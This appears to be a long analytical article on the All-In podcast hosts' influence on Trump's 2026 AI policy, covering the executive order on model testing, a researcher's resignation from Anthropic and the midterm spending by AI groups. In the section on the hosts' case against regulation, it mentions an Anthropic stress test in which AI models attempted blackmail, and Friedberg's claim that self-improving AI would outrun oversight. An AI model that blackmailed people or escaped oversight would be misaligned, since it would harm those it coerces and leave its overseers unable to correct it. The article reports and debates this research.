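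Sacks was not the only person with objections. Axios and the Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump before he cancelled the signing. Musk called this false and wrote that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg's conversation came afterwards. Both men had reasons to avoid blame, but if both denials are true, Sacks was the only one of the three to speak to Trump before the decision. Semafor's sources gave some of the credit to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office. Four people told Politico that Trump had postponed partly because several leading chief executives could not attend. That could plausibly explain a delay to a public event, but it seems a weak reason to abandon the policy.

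Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the official who accused Sacks of derailing the order seems to have wanted it signed. Sacks did not answer Politico's request for comment. But several news organisations independently reported that he was central to the decision, and no one has publicly denied that he made the call. Trump was already reluctant, and Sacks probably led him to cancel.

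Sacks did this in a private telephone call, not on the podcast. He had argued against pre-release approval on the show earlier that month, but none of these accounts suggests that Trump had heard the episode or that listeners put pressure on him. The next episode, whose notes list a segment on the order, came out on 22 May, after Trump had cancelled the signing (All-In, 2026). Sacks had access to Trump as a former czar, a fundraiser and the co-chair of the president's science advisory council. Musk and Zuckerberg, who do not host All-In, also had access to him.

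### The order Trump signed

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June, without a ceremony. Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had revived it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off the matter forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone, and Trump approved the order that night.

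The leaked draft and the signed order are nearly identical. The table compares the draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, with the White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
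| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Mandatory licensing | Clause states that the order does not authorise it | Same clause |
| Choice of models to cover | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury forms it with other agencies | Same |
| Commerce Department's role in the testing scheme | Head of its standards institute consulted | Commerce secretary consulted, through the head of the institute |
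| Use of AI for hacking | Attorney general to prioritise prosecutions | Same |

Citing one source, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with securing the 30-day limit, the voluntary framework and an agreement that the order would cover only advanced models. The source added that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the ban on mandatory licensing. The leaked draft already contained all of this except the 30-day limit. Sacks may have won the other points during earlier drafting, but his call on 21 May did not produce them. The call and the bargaining that followed cut the maximum review by 60 days, at least in the text, and industry officials had been asking for a bigger cut before the call.

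How much those 60 days matter depends on how officials use the scheme. Both versions set a maximum, so a company could have offered a week's access under either. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). That may be too optimistic, because the order counts the 30 days back from the day a developer gives the model to its trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a period before public release. The public could wait longer if those partners needed time to fix what they found.

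Sacks also said that participants in the talks had agreed to apply the order only to models that represented a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. The signed text contains no such limit and leaves the threshold to the director of the NSA. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomed the order but told O'Brien that this discretion was a "dangerous precedent" and that the government could use it against companies it was in conflict with, like Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

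## The autumn 2026 dispute over AI catastrophe and the charge of one-sided coverage

In September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic started a national political argument over the risk of an AI catastrophe. The hosts of All-In took a side within three days. Three days later, Trump took the same side in a phone call that the audience at the show's annual summit heard over a loudspeaker.

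### From Coxon's resignation to Trump's call

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic on the night of 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and were going ahead anyway. He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 70 million views by the time PBS News Hour covered it the next day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had said much the same before him. Coxon probably drew more attention because he was leaving a company that advertises its concern for safety.

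Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The All-In hosts had raised that suspicion in April, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. The notes for their 10 April episode include the question "serious or marketing stunt?" about the decision.

The hosts responded to Coxon in their next episode, on 11 September. According to Basu, they spent much of it portraying the backlash against the AI companies as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Sacks had made a similar accusation in November 2025, while he was AI czar. He said that money from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised, and that it also believed AI could speed up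 science and economic growth.

Donors fund AI safety groups, and some of those groups may well have helped spread Coxon's post. That would not show that anyone arranged his resignation, and it has no bearing on whether he was right. The accusation also became harder to sustain on 12 September, the day after the episode, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay proposing that the industry slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him within hours, and Elon Musk agreed too. Musk and Altman are old enemies who have fought each other in court, so it is hard to imagine them running a joint campaign, though they could still share a commercial interest in new rules.

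Technology shares fell on Monday 14 September, with Nvidia losing 3.4%, as investors worried that a slowdown would cut spending. That morning Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was halfway through an interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump phoned. Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, calling the warnings "a hoax". He added that opposition to AI helped people who did not want it to succeed: "That could be political people. It could also be China." Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and the crowd applauded (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*).

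Huang was more careful than the president. At the same event he credited Coxon with "great courage" and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously. Scribner reported that Huang rejected predictions that AI would end the world as "not grounded in science", but thought that any laboratory which believed it was losing control should slow down or pause. He also said that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Nvidia would lose a great deal from a slowdown, since its chips run most of the models in question, but Huang, unlike Trump and the hosts, rejected Coxon's conclusion without questioning his motives.

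Stanciuc pointed out that Trump had dismissed fears of extinction before he made the call. Trump also phoned a guest rather than one of the hosts. The summit gave him a sympathetic crowd and a clip that spread quickly online, but it was not the source of his opinion.

### The hosts' case against regulation

The hosts had set out their case at length on 21 August, less than three weeks before Coxon resigned. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported a new AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. Sacks argued that the regulator would in effect be a government agency. He said new models would have to queue for approval, as drugs do, and the delay would protect the leading companies. He also argued that FINRA itself mainly protects big banks from start-ups, according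 to *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Shortform's summary of the episode.

Regulatory capture is a real danger, and it is reasonable to be suspicious when the leading companies in a market ask for a regulator. But companies can gain from a rule even if the risk behind it is real. Coxon does not fit the capture theory well, because he gave up his job and attacked the two companies that were supposed to profit from the fear. OpenAI does not fit it neatly either, because Altman supported the FINRA model while the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the largest donors to a political network that campaigns for light regulation.

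Sacks also accused Anthropic of manufacturing alarm. He called its warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years unsubstantiated. Amodei made that forecast in 2025, so it is too early to say it was wrong. Sacks also criticised a study in which Anthropic's researchers got AI models to attempt blackmail, saying they had tried more than 200 prompts to produce an alarming result and then promoted it on the television programme *60 Minutes*. His objection to the publicity was reasonable, because a test built to provoke bad behaviour does not show viewers how often it would happen in ordinary use. Such a test can still show that the behaviour is possible, which is the usual purpose of a stress test.

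Sacks's warning about open models, which anyone can download and run, deserves more weight. He predicted that regulators would end up banning these models by applying safety standards that open models, by design, cannot meet. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a rule requiring either would leave the market to Anthropic, OpenAI and other sellers of closed models. Palihapitiya added that outsiders can inspect an open model and follow its reasoning, but must trust the company selling a closed model to tell them what it is doing. That is a good argument for openness in research but a weaker one against testing before release, because by the time outsiders find a dangerous ability in an open model, everyone else has the model too.

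New rules are unnecessary only if the companies can control the danger themselves. Sacks said on the podcast that they should coordinate through published papers, conferences and open standards, and that liability law already gave them reason to be careful. During the September dispute he told an interviewer that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The best evidence for his view that companies can regulate themselves is that Anthropic held back Mythos when no law required it to.

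Coxon complained that this restraint is not enough, because people who recognise the danger keep building anyway. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Liability does not solve this problem, since courts award damages after the harm is done and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Coxon described. Sacks's position works for ordinary product faults and for dangers that a company can contain by delaying one release, but it does little to stop a race that each company says it would leave if the others did.

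As a last defence, the hosts warned on 21 August that heavy American regulation would drive talent and capital abroad and give China the lead. This assumes that China would not accept a matching slowdown, which may well be right, since China would have to trust foreign inspectors or American promises. The argument is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one to a 30-day test of a new model. Sacks had accepted a voluntary version of such a test in June. He also weakened the argument when, as czar, he helped open the Chinese market to American AI chips. If the American lead is too narrow to risk slowing down, it is hard to see why the United States should sell China the hardware to catch up.

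Friedberg took the reasoning furthest, saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, would make traditional oversight obsolete. He argued that a laboratory that had achieved it could move to any country with chips, electricity and an internet connection, so the United States should avoid driving such laboratories away. But his premise is close to what frightens Coxon, and it is a reason to want international rules as well as a reason to keep the laboratories in the United States.

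### How much the hosts disagree

Critics accuse the show of being an echo chamber for rich technology investors. Koebler made the charge most sharply after the November midterms, but *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, an essay from Sacks's time as czar, had already applied it to AI. The essay complained that the hosts had attacked nearly everyone who worried about AI or opposed the administration's strategy, often with "Obvious Nonsense", but credited them with repeatedly agreeing that the existential risk from AI is real. On that point the hosts were closer to Coxon than to Trump, who had appeared on their stage and called it a hoax.

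The hosts do argue with one another and with their guests. In April's Mythos episode, Sacks accused Anthropic of scare tactics and the investor Brad Gerstner defended the company, according to Synopstream, which publishes summaries of the show. On 29 May the hosts disagreed over whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created, according to StationLM's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026). In July Anthropic and OpenAI published a letter calling for a slowdown, and the hosts debated whether it was sincere or an attempt at regulatory capture, according to StationLM's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026).

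The episode of 21 August had much less of this on AI. Amodei was its main subject, and its title referred to him defending himself, but Shortform's summary attributes arguments only to the four hosts. In its account, nobody defended the proposed regulator, questioned Sacks's claim that Anthropic had orchestrated the fear, or pointed out that Friedberg's prediction about self-improving AI was hard to reconcile with the complaint about doomsday stories. The summary may have left out a brief objection, but it would probably have included a sustained defence of regulation.

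The same episode was surprisingly critical of Trump. The panel argued that his administration had neglected housing and childcare in favour of foreign wars and cryptocurrency, which had been one of Sacks's two policy areas. Palihapitiya complained that Silicon Valley had given up idealism to pursue wealth. Calacanis, the show's regular critic of Trump, goes further, though Basu found that he broadly agreed with his co-hosts on AI.

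The choice of guests follows a similar pattern. In August, the Democrat Rahm Emanuel gave a long interview about foreign policy, immigration, education and the budget. All-In's description of it does not mention AI regulation. In October the guest was Ben Horowitz, who had helped to finance the campaign for light regulation. He, Sacks, Palihapitiya and Calacanis discussed whether the AI boom was a bubble. All four thought it was not, according to 鲍's article *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?") on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. They talked about Anthropic mostly as an investment. Palihapitiya advised it to accept a valuation of $1 trillion instead of $2 trillion to raise more money for computing power.

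The echo-chamber charge is therefore too broad for the show as a whole but fairly accurate on AI regulation. The show aired real disagreement about jobs, Trump and even Anthropic's honesty. But no one in these episodes argued for binding safety rules, although the heads of several leading AI companies were making a version of that argument at the time.

### The assessment of the network and the choice of Clayton

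Basu published the Axios assessment of All-In on 23 September, nine days after Trump's call. He argued that Trump's AI doctrine "increasingly bears the stamp" of the podcast and that the podcast's network was supplying the White House with ideas and people. He also described a fear inside the AI laboratories that warnings about catastrophic risk would come to sound like opposition to Trump, making safety another partisan issue. The White House replied by praising Trump's openness to technology leaders and did not dispute that he listened to them.

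The choice of a new AI czar would test the claim about people. Trump had announced on the weekend before the article appeared that he would appoint one, and Palihapitiya was among the names in circulation. In October he chose Jay Clayton, a lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Three other officials joined Clayton on what Trump called the Super Intelligence Force: Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office.

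None of the four is a host of All-In. Kupor came from Andreessen Horowitz, so he better illustrates that firm's influence than the podcast's. Being mentioned for a job is weak evidence of influence, and Palihapitiya may never have been a serious candidate. Still, Trump had a free choice for the most important AI post in his government, and he picked a financial regulator over the host who was available. That does not rule out advice from Sacks, who could have recommended Clayton or been content with him. But it suggests that the movement of people, as distinct from ideas, from the show to the White House has depended heavily on Sacks.

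### The midterms

The technology industry also tried to shape AI policy through congressional elections. Basu reported that Sacks had "blessed" a midterm operation of more than $100 million, built to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher regulation. A separate network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million and favored light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, an opposing group with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

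Both networks worked through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on House and Senate races, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That is less than the planned size of the operation Sacks endorsed, so his allies either spent far less on congressional races than they had advertised or spent the money in ways the tracker does not count as AI super PAC spending.

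Leading the Future's biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October AI super PACs were changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

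The general election went worse. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It was the AI industry's largest bet on a competitive race that autumn. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other spending went to safe seats. White (2026) observed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that such bets produce a flattering record because the candidates would have won anyway. Of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Crypto groups supplied most of that money, so the result is weaker evidence about AI groups than it seems.

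Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including those Public First helped, which suggests a bad year for Republicans more than a verdict on AI law. The votes on data centres are better evidence of public opinion of the industry. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, although someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or noise and have no opinion about catastrophic risk.

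The hosts discussed the defeat in an election-night livestream and an episode the following weekend. Sacks blamed the media and the economic mood. "We lost all the podcast bros," he said, and he argued that Republicans depend on podcasts because the established media are against them. He thought the economy was "quite good" and that voters were reacting to a "narrative around affordability". Calacanis talked about the anger of "the bottom half of non-equity holders", and Palihapitiya wanted wage earners to "feel more ownership" of the economy.

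In *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) took this as proof that the hosts were out of touch. He cited survey data showing that more than half of Americans could not afford to save for emergencies or the future, and mocked the hosts for discussing anger at "oligarchs" without seeing that it was aimed at them. Koebler plainly dislikes the hosts and is a little unfair to them. In August they had spent a large part of an episode on the cost of living, and Calacanis had quoted a figure that 63% of Americans lived pay cheque to pay cheque. But Koebler's criticism of Sacks is justified. In August Sacks had treated the hardship as real, blaming government for soaring prices in housing, healthcare and education, but in November, after his party had lost, he described it as a problem of perception.
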